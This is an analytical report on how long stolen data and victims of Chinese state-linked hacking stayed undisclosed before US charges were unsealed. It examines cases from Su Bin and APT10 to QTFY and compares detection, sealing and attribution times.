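The C-17 intrusion began in January 2010. The Register (2014) traces that date to a report quoted in the complaint, and the emails support it. The hackers may have copied some files later, so the publication lag from theft to unsealing is at most 53 or 54 months, about four and a half years. For the files Su highlighted, it is at most 53 months, because the hacker was still waiting for Su's instructions until 25 January.

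Boeing said the FBI and Air Force investigators told it about the breach in 2012. If the company had noticed nothing before then, it was unaware of the hackers for 23 to 35 months. The hackers' emails described Boeing's firewalls and intrusion detection systems, yet the company thanked the government for bringing the problem to its attention. The public found out 18 to 30 months after Boeing was told.

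Investigators may have noticed the theft before they told Boeing, which would make the detection lag shorter. They eventually obtained the conspirators' emails, but nobody has said when they first read them. They may have been watching in 2010, or pieced the theft together two years later from old messages.

The emails show that the thieves had the fighter documents by certain dates, but not when they stole them. By the unsealing, they had held the F-22 presentation for at least 51 months and the F-35 plan for at least 27. If no earlier paper named EDO, it was not named until at least 75 months after the theft, two years after the theft itself became public.

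In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers, possibly Chinese, had broken into Pentagon computers holding information about the F-35. No published evidence connects that intrusion with Su's group, and the Journal's later summary of its report does not mention a flight test plan. People who followed the news knew that the F-35 programme was a target, but they could not have known that its flight test plan was being translated in 2012.

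The details of one theft are still only partly public. In the November 2011 report, on what prosecutors call "Project A", Su described the stolen material as "the highest-level classification we have seen" from the US military. The sentencing papers explain at length why he wrote the report and who was meant to read it, but do not identify Project A.

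## What did the APT10 charges reveal, and what did they withhold?

Prosecutors left almost every victim unidentified in the APT10 case, compared with a single project in the Su Bin case. A federal grand jury in Manhattan indicted two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, on 17 December 2018, and the court unsealed the indictment three days later.

APT10 is security researchers' name for the hacking group the two men allegedly belonged to. *United States of America v. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2018) alleges that both worked for Huaying Haitai, a company in Tianjin, and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence service. Zhu allegedly broke into computers and recruited other hackers, and Zhang allegedly developed and tested malicious software. Both face charges of conspiracy to break into computers, conspiracy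 to commit wire fraud, and aggravated identity theft, the last for using employees' stolen logins. Prosecutors did not charge economic espionage or trade secret theft, though they had in the case over the Westinghouse designs.

The charges are allegations, and both men were still at large a year later. *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers*, a Reuters investigation (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019), reports that China's Foreign Ministry called the charges "warrantless accusations". The ministry also said that the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets. The US Justice Department called such denials "ritualistic and bogus".

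### Two campaigns

The older campaign began in about 2006 and targeted technology companies and US government agencies. Prosecutors say the group got into the computers of more than 45 of them, in at least 12 states, and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. The group relied on spearphishing. Employees of a helicopter manufacturer, for example, received an email with the subject "C17 Antenna problems" that appeared to come from a communications company. The attached Word document installed software that recorded passwords as people typed them.

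Prosecutors don't date any theft in this campaign or say when it ended. The hackers' tools included a program called Poison Ivy, and PwC UK's *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017) found that APT10 stopped using it after the security company FireEye described it in a 2013 report. Any theft that relied on Poison Ivy was therefore probably about five years old, or older, when the court unsealed the indictment.

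The later campaign began by 2014 and targeted managed service providers, companies that have access to many organisations' computer systems because they run them. Prosecutors say APT10 used these providers to reach clients in at least 12 countries. They list 14 client companies as victims and say the group registered about 1,300 internet domains for the campaign.

None of the 14 entries has a date or a description of what the hackers took. In the army officers' case, prosecutors could name the day someone copied the pipe designs. They may not have had such detail for APT10, where they say the hackers usually deleted the stolen files from the computers they had used, which kept investigators from identifying those files. Prosecutors presumably mean the packed copies, since missing originals would have given the hackers away. Stubbs and colleagues also report that intruders altered logs at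 the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, which could not always tell what data they were after.

### How one provider opens many networks

Managed service providers remotely install updates, fix faults and move data for their clients, so their staff need administrator passwords and a permanent connection to the clients' networks. PwC UK described this as "unfettered and direct access".

The hackers first got into the provider, either by emailing its administrators or by going through one of its contractors. They installed malicious software disguised as ordinary system files and used it to steal administrators' usernames and passwords. Next they looked for jump servers, which connect a provider's network to its clients' networks. From a jump server they could log into a client's computers with Remote Desktop, a standard Windows tool for controlling a computer remotely.

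To the client, this looked like its own provider at work. The hackers used a valid account over an approved connection and did not need to install anything on the client's machine, so antivirus software might have nothing to detect. An FBI agent on the case said the hackers "basically look like any other traffic", according to *Ghosts in the Clouds*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Barry and Volz, 2019).

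The hackers took data out in a similar way. They packed files into encrypted archives, often placed the archives in the Recycle Bin, and sent them to the provider or another of its clients, then collected them from there. Anyone watching the victim's network would have seen data going to a company it already did business with. One firm later found that hackers had been using its network to store data from at least five other companies.

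An Australian case shows the method at a single company. In March 2017 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), a government agency, received a report of malicious software on a computer at a construction services firm. The hackers had installed it through a legitimate administrator account at the firm's managed service provider, according to SBS's *Chinese hackers target Australian firm*. The public learned of the intrusion at least 20 months later, when the ACSC published its technical findings on 21 December 2018, the day after the APT10 charges were unsealed in New York. The ACSC's *Compromise of an Australian Company via their Managed Service Provider* (2018) identifies the victim only as the Australian arm of a multinational.

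### Which victims the indictment names

| Victims | Named | Described only by type |
|---|---|---|
| Technology campaign, data stolen | NASA's Goddard centre and Jet Propulsion Laboratory | 15 companies, seven of them in aviation, space or satellites |
| Technology campaign, access only | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | at least 25 companies |
| Provider campaign | none | 14 client companies and one provider with offices in New York |
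| Personnel records | US Navy | none |

All four named victims are government organisations. Prosecutors describe the companies without naming them, as "a mining company" or "an automotive supplier company". They list the states and countries where victims were located but do not match them to the companies, so a reader cannot tell whether the mining company was in Brazil or Canada.

Prosecutors did not explain why they named only government bodies. The most likely reason is the one David Hickton gave for the refusals he met in Pittsburgh. A company may worry about its shareholders and its business in China, while a government agency such as NASA has no shareholders.

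The indictment is most specific about the Navy's loss. Prosecutors say the group broke into more than 40 computers and took the personal details of more than 100,000 personnel, including Social Security numbers, dates of birth and salaries. They do not say when this happened or how the hackers got in.

The public may already have known about part of this. In November 2016 the U.S. Navy's *Security Breach Notification of Sailors' PII* (2016) announced that "unknown individuals" had accessed the names and Social Security numbers of 134,386 current and former sailors. The breach involved a laptop used by an employee of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), a large service provider, and the Navy announced it 27 days after HPE reported it. The number of sailors fits the indictment, and HPE turned out to be one of APT10's victims. But the Navy's notice describes one laptop while the indictment describes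 40 computers, and neither document connects the two events. If they are the same theft, sailors learned from the indictment who had taken their data, two years after the Navy announced the breach.

Officials also held back names on the Chinese side. Former US officials told Barry and Volz that the government had hoped to name about six people, some with direct ties to Chinese intelligence, and to impose sanctions. It spent months arguing over what to disclose and how a case might affect trade talks, and in the end named two people.

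### What PwC and BAE Systems had already published

The provider campaign was public knowledge 20 months before the indictment. The accounting and consulting firm PwC UK and the defence company BAE Systems published their findings on 4 April 2017 (BAE Systems, *APT10*, 2017), calling the campaign Operation Cloud Hopper. They described how the hackers moved from providers to clients, analysed the hackers' software and domains, and judged that APT10 was very likely based in China.

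PwC had known for at least a year. Kris McConkey, one of its investigators, told the Journal that his team found the hackers in early 2016 during a routine security audit of a consulting firm. They took it for a one-off until they saw the same pattern at other clients. McConkey would not name any victims or providers because he had signed nondisclosure agreements, and the 2017 report does not name them either. PwC said it had worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to notify providers and known victims.

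The indictment revealed less about the provider campaign than its publicity suggested, adding the two defendants, the alleged link to the ministry, and the clients' industries. It revealed more about the older campaign, which prosecutors said began about three years before December 2009, PwC UK's date for APT10's earliest known activity.

Part of that history was already public. Prosecutors say that InfraGard, a partnership between US businesses and the FBI, published some of the group's domains in February 2007. Somebody had noticed part of the operation within about a year of its start, but the public would not have learned from a list of domains who was using them or what they had stolen. The hackers soon abandoned those domains. Prosecutors say they also switched to new software and domains after a security firm's April 2017 report, presumably Cloud Hopper. Publishing the group's methods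 helped defenders for a while, but it also let the hackers see what to change.

### How the providers' names came out

On the day the charges were unsealed, Reuters (2018) named HPE and IBM as breached providers, citing five unnamed sources. A British government spokeswoman had declined to name any, telling Reuters that identifying them would put them "at an unfair disadvantage to their competitors".

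She had reason to expect commercial harm, but the fall in share prices that day is poor evidence of it. CRN's *HPE, IBM Among The MSPs Breached By Chinese Hackers* reports that HPE's shares closed down almost 4% and IBM's down 3%. Those figures cover the whole day, but the story appeared only about half an hour before trading ended.

Reuters named six more providers in June 2019, and the Journal added two that December.

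| Provider | First named | Response |
|---|---|---|
| HPE | December 2018 | worked "diligently" to protect customers |
| IBM | December 2018 | no evidence that hackers compromised sensitive corporate data |
| DXC Technology | June 2019 | no material impact on DXC or its customers |
| Computer Sciences Corporation | June 2019 | none of its own, as it became part of DXC in 2017 |
| Fujitsu, Tata Consultancy Services, NTT Data, Dimension Data | June 2019 | declined to comment |
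| Tieto | December 2019 | declined to comment |
| CGI | December 2019 | did not respond |

No provider in the table denied that hackers had got in. DXC denied only a material impact. IBM's lack of evidence is less reassuring because these hackers routinely deleted evidence.

The evidence that HPE was breached is strong. Stubbs and colleagues interviewed 30 people and read hundreds of pages of documents, including internal company papers. One chart listed HPE's investigations by customer, with a code name for each. SKF, a Swedish manufacturer on that chart, confirmed it knew of a breach linked to the attack on HPE but had not found that anyone accessed commercially sensitive information. For the providers that declined to comment, readers have to rely on the reporters and their sources.

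Reuters also named seven client companies: Ericsson, SKF, the travel booking company Sabre, the US Navy shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, the Finnish manufacturer Valmet, the Brazilian mining company Vale, and the Swiss biotechnology firm Syngenta. Huntington Ingalls said it was confident that nobody had breached its data through HPE or DXC. Barry and Volz added the mining company Rio Tinto and the electronics and healthcare company Philips. Rio Tinto declined to comment, and Philips said it had dealt with the attempts so far.

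The Journal also mentioned Deutsche Bank, Allianz and GlaxoSmithKline, but only as companies that had relationships with breached providers. That does not show that hackers entered their systems, and Allianz said it had found no sign of the hackers.

### Clients who did not know what their providers knew

In the earlier cases, the victim either knew about the intrusion or didn't. But a provider can know that hackers have reached a client when the client doesn't know.

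Former HPE employees told Reuters that managers had warned them not to tell Sabre everything about a breach they were investigating in 2015. "Limiting knowledge to the customer was key," one said. Jeanette Manfra, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, said her department had asked providers to notify their customers but could not force them to. HPE told the Journal that it had cooperated fully with the government from the start, and told Reuters that the security of customer data was its top priority, but neither statement establishes how much HPE told Sabre.

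HPE's predecessor, Hewlett Packard, found malicious code on a server in 2012, and outside experts traced infections back to at least January 2010. The company had been unaware of them for 23 to 35 months, the same range as for Boeing. A client whose data passed through those servers could have been unaware for much longer. The detection lag would not show this, because it ends when anyone first notices the intrusion. Reuters reports that several Chinese groups took part in the hacking, so the 2010 infections may not have been APT10's work.

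Sabre's name became public before its provider's, the reverse of the order for most of the other clients. In 2015, Sabre disclosed an incident involving servers run by an unnamed third party, and press reports at the time linked the hackers to China. The public did not learn until 2019 that the third party was HPE.

### Publication lag and naming lag

Since prosecutors date no theft in either campaign, we can only measure from the start of each, which gives the longest possible wait.

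The older campaign may have included thefts from as early as 2006, which would make the publication lag almost 13 years. For the two NASA centres, the naming lag is the same as the publication lag if nobody had reported the thefts earlier. The indictment described the thefts from companies only in outline and did not name the companies, so it ended their publication lag but not their naming lag.

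The provider campaign became public in stages.

| What became public | Date | Months since January 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| the campaign and its methods | 4 April 2017 | 39 |
| the charges and the clients' industries | 20 December 2018 | 59 |
| HPE and IBM | 20 December 2018 | 59 |
| six more providers and seven clients | 26 June 2019 | 65 |
| CGI, Tieto, Rio Tinto and Philips | 30 December 2019 | 71 |

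Like Mandiant's report on the army hackers, the Cloud Hopper report did not end the publication lag for any particular theft. A Rio Tinto shareholder who read it in 2017 would have learned nothing about Rio Tinto. Hackers had entered the company's systems through CGI as early as 2013, according to the Journal's sources, so its naming lag was roughly six to seven years. Ericsson found in September 2016 that intruders had returned through HPE, and the public read about it 32 or 33 months later, a delay that included no time spent on detection.

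The indictment lists at least 59 victims, counting the unnamed provider. About 93% of them were anonymous on the day it was unsealed. Some of the companies that reporters later named fit its descriptions well. For example, Syngenta, which is Swiss, could be the biotechnology company, since Switzerland is on the indictment's list of countries. If we count every plausible match as correct, roughly 80% of the victims were still unnamed at the end of 2019. Neither Reuters nor the Journal named any of the 40 or more technology companies in the older campaign, the victims most like an AI developer.

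The true share is probably higher, because the indictment lists only some of the victims. It includes one mining company, while reporters named two. The Journal identified hundreds of firms that had dealings with breached providers, and nobody has established how many of them the hackers entered. The unsealed charges confirmed the campaign, but most of the companies it affected remained unidentified, and some may not have known they were affected.

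## How long was the wait, case by case?

The APT10 indictment stayed sealed for only three days, but the hacking it described had begun almost 13 years earlier. The table lists it with the army officers' case, Su Bin's case and six others. Su has admitted his part, but the rest of the table consists of allegations. A dash marks a missing date.

| Case | First alleged intrusion | A dated theft | Filed | Unsealed | Victims named | Already public |
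|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese army officers | by June 2008 | Westinghouse designs, 6 May 2010 | 1 May 2014 | 19 May 2014 | all six | the hacking unit, from February 2013 |
| Su Bin | January 2010 | C-17 files, after 25 January 2010 | 27 June 2014 | 10 July 2014 | Boeing | no |
| Siemens, Moody's and Trimble | 2011 | Moody's emails, 2011 | 13 September 2017 | 27 November 2017 | all three | the hackers' employer, from May 2017 |
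| Jet engine | January 2010 | – | 25 October 2018 | October 2018 | mostly not | unclear |
| APT10 | about 2006 | – | 17 December 2018 | 20 December 2018 | four government bodies | the later campaign, from April 2017 |
| i-Soon, a hacking contractor | about 2016 | – | – | 5 March 2025 | a few targets | company files, from 2024 |
| Two APT27 hackers | August 2013 | – | – | 5 March 2025 | the US Treasury | the Treasury hack, by January 2025 |
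| Xu Zewei | February 2020 | researchers' emails, after 22 February 2020 | November 2023 | 8 July 2025 | no | the later campaign, from March 2021 |
| QTFY, a hacking group | 2018 | several organisations' data, May 2024 | – | 26 August 2026 | some agencies | unclear |

The QTFY document is an affidavit that the FBI used to seize internet domains, not an indictment. It belongs here because it also publicly revealed intrusions that were already years old.

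### Siemens, Moody's, Trimble and the jet engine

The 2017 case barely counts as a state intrusion. Prosecutors in Pittsburgh charged three men from Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, but as individuals, Global News reported. The indictment does not mention a link to the Chinese government, according to *Wu Yingzhuo, Dong Hao and Xia Lei indictment (2017)*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. Outside researchers had publicly made that link in May 2017, tying Boyusec to a group called APT3 and APT3 to China's Ministry of State Security.

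The men allegedly monitored the email of an economist at Moody's Analytics and took data from the transport, technology and energy units of Siemens. They also targeted Trimble while it was developing a satellite navigation system. Trimble said no client was breached. The earliest dated intrusion was at Moody's, whose email server they allegedly hacked in 2011, according to IndustryWeek's *US Charges Three Chinese for Hacking Siemens, Moody's, Trimble* (2017). The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm* says the hacking of the three companies continued until May 2017.

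The indictment is dated 13 September, according to the press report *Chinese Cybersecurity Workers Hacked Firms, US Charges*. The court unsealed it 75 days later, on 27 November. Prosecutors told reporters that the Chinese government already knew about it. Boyusec disbanded soon afterwards.

The jet-engine case is closer to the theft of Westinghouse's reactor designs. A French aerospace manufacturer was developing a turbofan engine for airliners with a US company. HSToday reported that intelligence officers in Jiangsu province and their hackers allegedly tried to steal the technology from January 2010 to May 2015. Two insiders allegedly helped them hack the French company, which had an office in the province. The hackers also allegedly broke into companies in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that made parts for the engine.

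A Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable engine at the time, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. Indicts Chinese Hacker-Spies in Conspiracy to Steal Aerospace Secrets*. The Justice Department's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal* lists engine data among the group's targets, along with other intellectual property and confidential business information.

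More than three years passed between the last alleged activity and the charges. In the Boyusec case the gap was about six months, although the hacking in both cases started at about the same time.

### i-Soon and the Treasury hack

On 5 March 2025 the US government announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals in three indictments. The largest, in New York, accuses eight employees of the company i-Soon and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, of hacking from about 2016 to about 2023. The Justice Department (2025) alleges that i-Soon sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of China's police and intelligence agencies, and charged them between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

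Lyngaas (2025) reported in *US charges Chinese hackers who allegedly caused millions of dollars’ worth* that none of the 12 was in US custody when the charges became public. Liu Pengyu, a Chinese embassy spokesman, repeated his government's denial that it conducts hacking operations.

The Justice Department named a few of i-Soon's alleged targets, including the New York State Assembly and the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia. It described most of the others only by type, such as "a large religious organization". The hackers did not necessarily get into every target's systems. Lyngaas mentions a failed attempt in 2017 to access the email accounts of Defense Intelligence Agency employees.

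Much of i-Soon's business was public before the charges. In 2024 an unidentified source leaked confidential company files, including a list of contracts with Chinese police, intelligence and military customers. If the files identified a victim and what the hackers took, that victim's publication lag ended in 2024.

In the other two indictments, both in Washington, prosecutors accuse Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai of hacking for profit. They place both in APT27, which security companies also call Silk Typhoon, Emissary Panda and several other names. Prosecutors say the pair and their accomplices stole data between August 2013 and December 2024 and sold it to customers, some of it through i-Soon.

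The public waited more than 11 years, counting from August 2013. But the same court papers also cover a hack that became public almost at once. Hackers targeted the US Treasury between about September and December 2024, and investigators traced servers they used to an account that Yin and his accomplices had set up. The Treasury imposed sanctions on Yin for his alleged part in the hack on 17 January 2025, so the publication lag was at most four months. The public learned of this hack well before the court unsealed anything because the victim, a government department, had announced it.

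### Xu Zewei and the vaccine researchers' email

Italian police arrested Xu Zewei on 3 July 2025 as he got off a flight from China to Milan, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*. Five days later, a federal court in Texas unsealed an indictment of Xu and another Chinese man, Zhang Yu. A grand jury had returned the indictment in November 2023.

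Prosecutors say Xu worked for Shanghai Powerock Network, one of many Chinese companies that hack for the government, and took orders from the Shanghai bureau of the Ministry of State Security. The charges concern two sets of intrusions between February 2020 and June 2021.

The first set targeted research on COVID-19. On about 19 February 2020, Xu allegedly told a bureau officer that he had broken into the network of a research university in southern Texas. On about 22 February, the officer told him to target the mailboxes of particular virologists and immunologists. Xu later confirmed that he had the contents. The announcements don't date that confirmation, so the publication lag was at most 64 months.

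Of those 64 months, 44 or 45 passed before the indictment. The indictment then stayed sealed for another 19 or 20, about 30% of the wait. No other case in the table with a known filing date stayed sealed for more than three months. Arrests ended the secrecy for both Su and Xu, but Su's arrest came the day after the complaint.

In the second set, Xu and his accomplices allegedly exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, software that organisations use to run their email. They installed web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server over the internet. Prosecutors say Xu told Zhang on about 30 January 2021 that he had broken into a second university in southern Texas. The group also broke into an international law firm and searched its mailboxes for terms such as "Chinese sources" and "HongKong".

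This part of the hacking belonged to a campaign known as HAFNIUM, which Microsoft made public in March 2021. Microsoft and other companies released tools that month for finding and removing the intruders, so the second university could have checked its servers within about two months of Xu's message. But hundreds of web shells were still on US computers at the end of March, and in April the Justice Department announced a court-approved operation to remove them. The US government publicly blamed the Ministry of State Security for the campaign that July.

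Xu allegedly stole email from researchers at the first university about a year before Microsoft's warning, and months before he began exploiting the Exchange flaws, so the warning would have done little to help that university. The public got its account of that theft from the indictment.

The FBI says HAFNIUM compromised more than 12,700 US organisations, according to the Justice Department. The department's announcement describes two of Xu's Exchange victims, the second university and the law firm, without naming them.

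Italy extradited Xu on 25 April 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy*, he appeared in a Houston court and stayed in custody awaiting a detention hearing on 30 April. On 7 October the State Department offered $10 million for information on the whereabouts of Zhang, who was still at large. *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese 'Hafnium' hacker* (Greig, 2026) recounts Xu's arrest and extradition but gives no plea or trial date. A news report would normally mention a guilty plea, so the charges against both men probably remain untested.

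### QTFY and the corrected announcement

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had seized three internet domains from a Chinese hacking group called QTFY. The group worked for a company in Nanjing whose customers allegedly included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. An FBI affidavit, filed in the Southern District of California and unsealed the same day, set out the evidence (Avcioglu, 2026, *Chinese-backed hackers targeted NASA, Fed, Justice Department, Senate*).

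QTFY ran two connected systems. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and infected them automatically. QTRouter then passed the hackers' traffic through infected devices near the target, so that an attack seemed to come from a local user. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* explains that the FBI could disable both systems by seizing the domains, because the domains were written into the software and the systems needed them to communicate.

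The intrusions with the clearest date took place in September 2024. CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* reported that the affidavit lists three unnamed Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, another health agency and an unnamed US maker of security devices. The public learned of these intrusions 22 or 23 months later.

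The news reports do not describe anything the hackers took from the laboratories, so the intrusions may not have involved theft. The table therefore takes its dated theft from an advisory that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber National Mission Force published on the same day as the affidavit. The advisory describes thefts of data from defence contractors, financial institutions and universities in May 2024, again without naming them.

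The department's first press release went further than the affidavit, listing the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA, the Justice Department itself and several others among the group's victims. News organisations repeated this, and CNA's headline said hackers had broken into the four named here.

On 28 August the department changed "victims" to "targets", explaining that, according to the affidavit, "all were targeted but only some were compromised" (Vicens and Satter, 2026, *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*). The clearest mistake was calling NASA a victim. According to a footnote in the affidavit, the hackers tried to get into NASA's network in August 2019 through a flaw in its remote-access software, but NASA had already patched it. An attempt on the Senate in March 2026 also failed.

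The court papers do not make clear how far the hackers got at several other agencies, according to ABC Audio's *FBI says Chinese hacking group targeted US government agencies for years* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) says in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* that corrections to hacking announcements are rare because officials usually draft them cautiously.

A reader relying on the first release could have calculated a seven-year publication lag for a NASA breach that never happened. The i-Soon, APT27 and Xu rows are also based on press releases, which might contain similar uncorrected mistakes.

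The affidavit also suggests that the government knew about QTFY long before the public did. The Record reports that investigators had been looking into QTFY's infrastructure since 2018 and traced the NASA attempt to addresses in China. This does not show when anyone noticed the intrusions at the laboratories.

A Chinese embassy spokesperson told reporters that China "firmly opposes and combats all forms of cyberattacks" and accused the United States of using the issue to smear it.

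### Ranges and medians

The first three columns of the next table show how many completed months passed before the court unsealed the papers, counted from the first alleged intrusion, the dated theft and the last alleged act respectively. Where only a month or year is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delay. For example, the alleged intrusion at Moody's is dated only to 2011, so the delay would be 70 months if it happened on the last day of that year and 82 months if it happened on the first.

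| Case | From first intrusion (months) | From dated theft (months) | From last alleged act (months) | Seal time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese army officers | 70–71 | 48 | 0–1 | 18 |
| Su Bin | 53–54 | at most 53 | 1–4 | 13 |
| Siemens, Moody's and Trimble | 70–82 | 70–82 | 5–6 | 75 |
| Jet engine | 104–105 | – | 40–41 | at most 6 |
| APT10 | 143–155 | – | – | 3 |
| i-Soon | 98–110 | – | 14–26 | – |
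| Two APT27 hackers | 138–139 | – | 2–3 | – |
| Xu Zewei | 64–65 | at most 64 | 48–49 | 586–615 |
| QTFY | 91–103 | 26–27 | 4–5 | – |
| **Median** | **91–103** | **53** | **about 5** | **15.5** |

The second column comes closest to the publication lag. It has values for five cases, which from shortest to longest are 26–27, 48, 53, 64 and 70–82 months. The median is Su Bin's 53 months, or almost four and a half years. The figures for Su and Xu are maximums. If Su's partners took the C-17 data a year later than assumed, the median would fall to 48 months.

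The median wait is about eight years from the first alleged intrusion but about five months from the last alleged act. Part of that gap arises because the columns cover different cases. But the five cases that appear in all three columns still have medians of 70–71 months from the first intrusion, 53 from the theft and 4–5 from the last act. Depending on the starting date, the same cases could be used to argue that state hacking stays hidden for most of a decade or that prosecutors publish within half a year.

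The dated theft is the best starting point for a question about a particular file, but it also requires choosing which theft to use. The army officers' indictment dates thefts from six organisations, and the table uses the one from Westinghouse because it involved technology. Using the theft of Alcoa's emails instead would raise the median publication lag from 53 to 64 months. Dropping QTFY, on the grounds that its affidavit is not a charge, would raise the median from 53 to between 58 and 59 months.

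Seal time is usually much shorter. The six known values are 3, at most 6, 13, 18, 75 and about 600 days, with a median of 15.5 days. The average is about four months, which isn't typical of the six because Xu's indictment stayed sealed about eight times as long as the next longest.

Nine cases are too few for any of these medians to be stable, and they are not a random sample. Three are included because they have unusually detailed papers, and the others because they are well known or recent. The table leaves out the APT40 charges of 2021, the charges over Russian hacking of energy companies, and the APT31 charges in the Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*. Grand juries returned the two Russian indictments in the summer of 2021, and they stayed sealed until March 2022. Adding just these two would triple the median seal time,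 from 15.5 days to 46.5.

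## What takes up the years before publication?

In cases where the theft is dated, the median time from theft to publication was 53 months. The typical charge stayed sealed for only about two weeks, so most of the wait came before charges were filed. Before prosecutors can file, somebody has to notice the intrusion, tell the victim, work out who was responsible, gather evidence usable in court and get agreement to go ahead. These stages overlap, and officials rarely give dates for them.

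### Noticing the intruder

Mandiant, the security company that exposed the Chinese army unit in 2013 and now belongs to Google, publishes yearly figures on the detection lag, which it calls dwell time. This is the number of days from an intruder's arrival until someone notices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

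The overall median is low because it combines spies, who gain by staying hidden, with extortion gangs, who have to reveal themselves to get paid. Suppose a firm investigates 100 intrusions, 80 by criminals whose victims notice within three weeks and 20 by spies who stay for four months. The median is three weeks or less, and it would be the same if the spies had stayed for four years. It rises when spies make up more of the cases, and Mandiant (2026) attributes the increase from 11 days to 14 largely to long-running espionage and the North Korean workers.

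The most careful groups stay hidden for longer than 122 days. Some now install a hidden program called BRICKSTORM on routers and other network equipment, which usually can't run ordinary security software and stores little for investigators to examine later. Kutscher reports dwell times of nearly 400 days for such intrusions. Many organisations delete their network logs after 90 days, so a victim that finds the program after 400 days has no network logs from the first ten months. It may be able to prove that someone got in, but not know how they did it or what they copied first. The missing logs could also leave prosecutors unable to date a theft.

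Four months is less than a tenth of the 53-month median wait. In the two cases with usable evidence, the share was larger but varied widely, from at most about an eighth of the wait for SolarWorld to around half for Boeing.

### Telling the victim

Victims found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders found it in the rest. For state intrusions the outsider is often the FBI, as it was for Boeing and SolarWorld.

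Nobody publishes figures on how long US agencies wait before warning a victim. The agencies have a reason to delay, because once a company shuts the hackers out, investigators can no longer watch them. David Hickton's investigators watched hackers at work in the army officers' case.

Sometimes the victim reports the hack to the government. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division from 2014 to 2016, said the Sony investigation moved quickly partly because the company "did the right thing and reported it to government," according to Federal News Network.

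### Putting a name to the hacker

Investigators may know which country was behind an intrusion long before they can name a person. On 19 December 2014, within weeks of the attack on Sony, the FBI blamed North Korea. Prosecutors did not publicly charge anyone until September 2018, when they named a single programmer, Park Jin Hyok. Identifying him probably didn't take the full 44 months, because the complaint also covers hacking up to August 2017.

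Unlike a press statement blaming a country, a criminal charge has to accuse somebody. Carlin explained why this is difficult in a 2016 article, whose introduction appears in Wittes (2016), *John Carlin on "Detect, Disrupt, Deter"*. Hackers route their traffic through other people's computers, so investigators have to trace it back machine by machine. Finding the last machine still doesn't tell them who was using it or who gave the orders. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, treats ultimate responsibility as a legal and political question as well as a factual one.

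Identifying suspects does not always cause the delay. In March 2013, more than a year before the first charges, the Washington think tank CSIS (2013) listed public reports that identified six groups and 14 individuals as responsible for cyber espionage, all but one of them connected to the Chinese government. A researcher can publish a name based on an online nickname and a careless domain registration, but a prosecutor needs more evidence than that to convince a jury.

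### Evidence for a courtroom

The government's best evidence may come from an intelligence source that it can't use in court or doesn't want to expose. Investigators may have to prove the same fact in a way they can describe publicly, such as with a search warrant for an email account. They could also wait until the source no longer matters. Hinck and Maurer (2019), in *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, warn that by then the hackers may have changed their methods or left the job, so the charges have less effect.

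In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers who had travelled to the Netherlands to spy on the world's chemical weapons inspectors, and put them on a plane home. Hinck and Maurer think the Dutch did not hand the men to the United States because the Justice Department had no sealed charges ready, although the men's diplomatic passports may also have been a reason. US prosecutors unsealed charges about six months later, in October. The Dutch had supplied the names, so this was probably a quick case.

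Attacks that became public early offer a better measure, because slow detection explains little of the delay in those cases. The gap in the table runs from the end of the alleged attack to the month the charges became public. All dates except those for Equifax come from Hinck and Maurer.

| Target | Attack ended | Charges public | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBO, a television company | August 2017 | November 2017 | 2–3 |
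| Democratic Party | November 2016 | July 2018 | 19–20 |
| Equifax, a credit reporting agency | 2017 | February 2020 | 25–37 |
| US banks | 2013 | March 2016 | 26–38 |
| Anthem, a health insurer | 2015 | May 2019 | 40–52 |

Anthem's wait is nearly as long as the median for the stolen files, even though the breach was public, so building a case can evidently take years by itself. HBO's short wait fits the thin indictment in that case. These attacks were also famous, which put prosecutors under pressure to act. Investigators might take longer to get to the theft of a file nobody has heard of.

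### Getting agreement

A company can slow a case by refusing to take part, and every company Hickton first approached refused. He took office about four years before the unsealing, but he did not say how much of that time he spent persuading them. Victims can also push a case forward. Hinck and Maurer say the 2016 charges against Iranian hackers were brought largely because the big banks wanted some public response to the attacks on their websites.

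The Justice Department guards its right to decide whether to charge someone, but it has less control over the timing. According to Hinck and Maurer, a very small group of officials from the White House and the State, Treasury and Commerce departments may discuss when to unseal an indictment, to prepare for the diplomatic consequences. Nobody has published how long these discussions take, but reports on the APT10 case suggest they can be difficult. The Treasury resisted sanctions on Chinese companies, and the Washington Post reported that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked them to protect trade talks.

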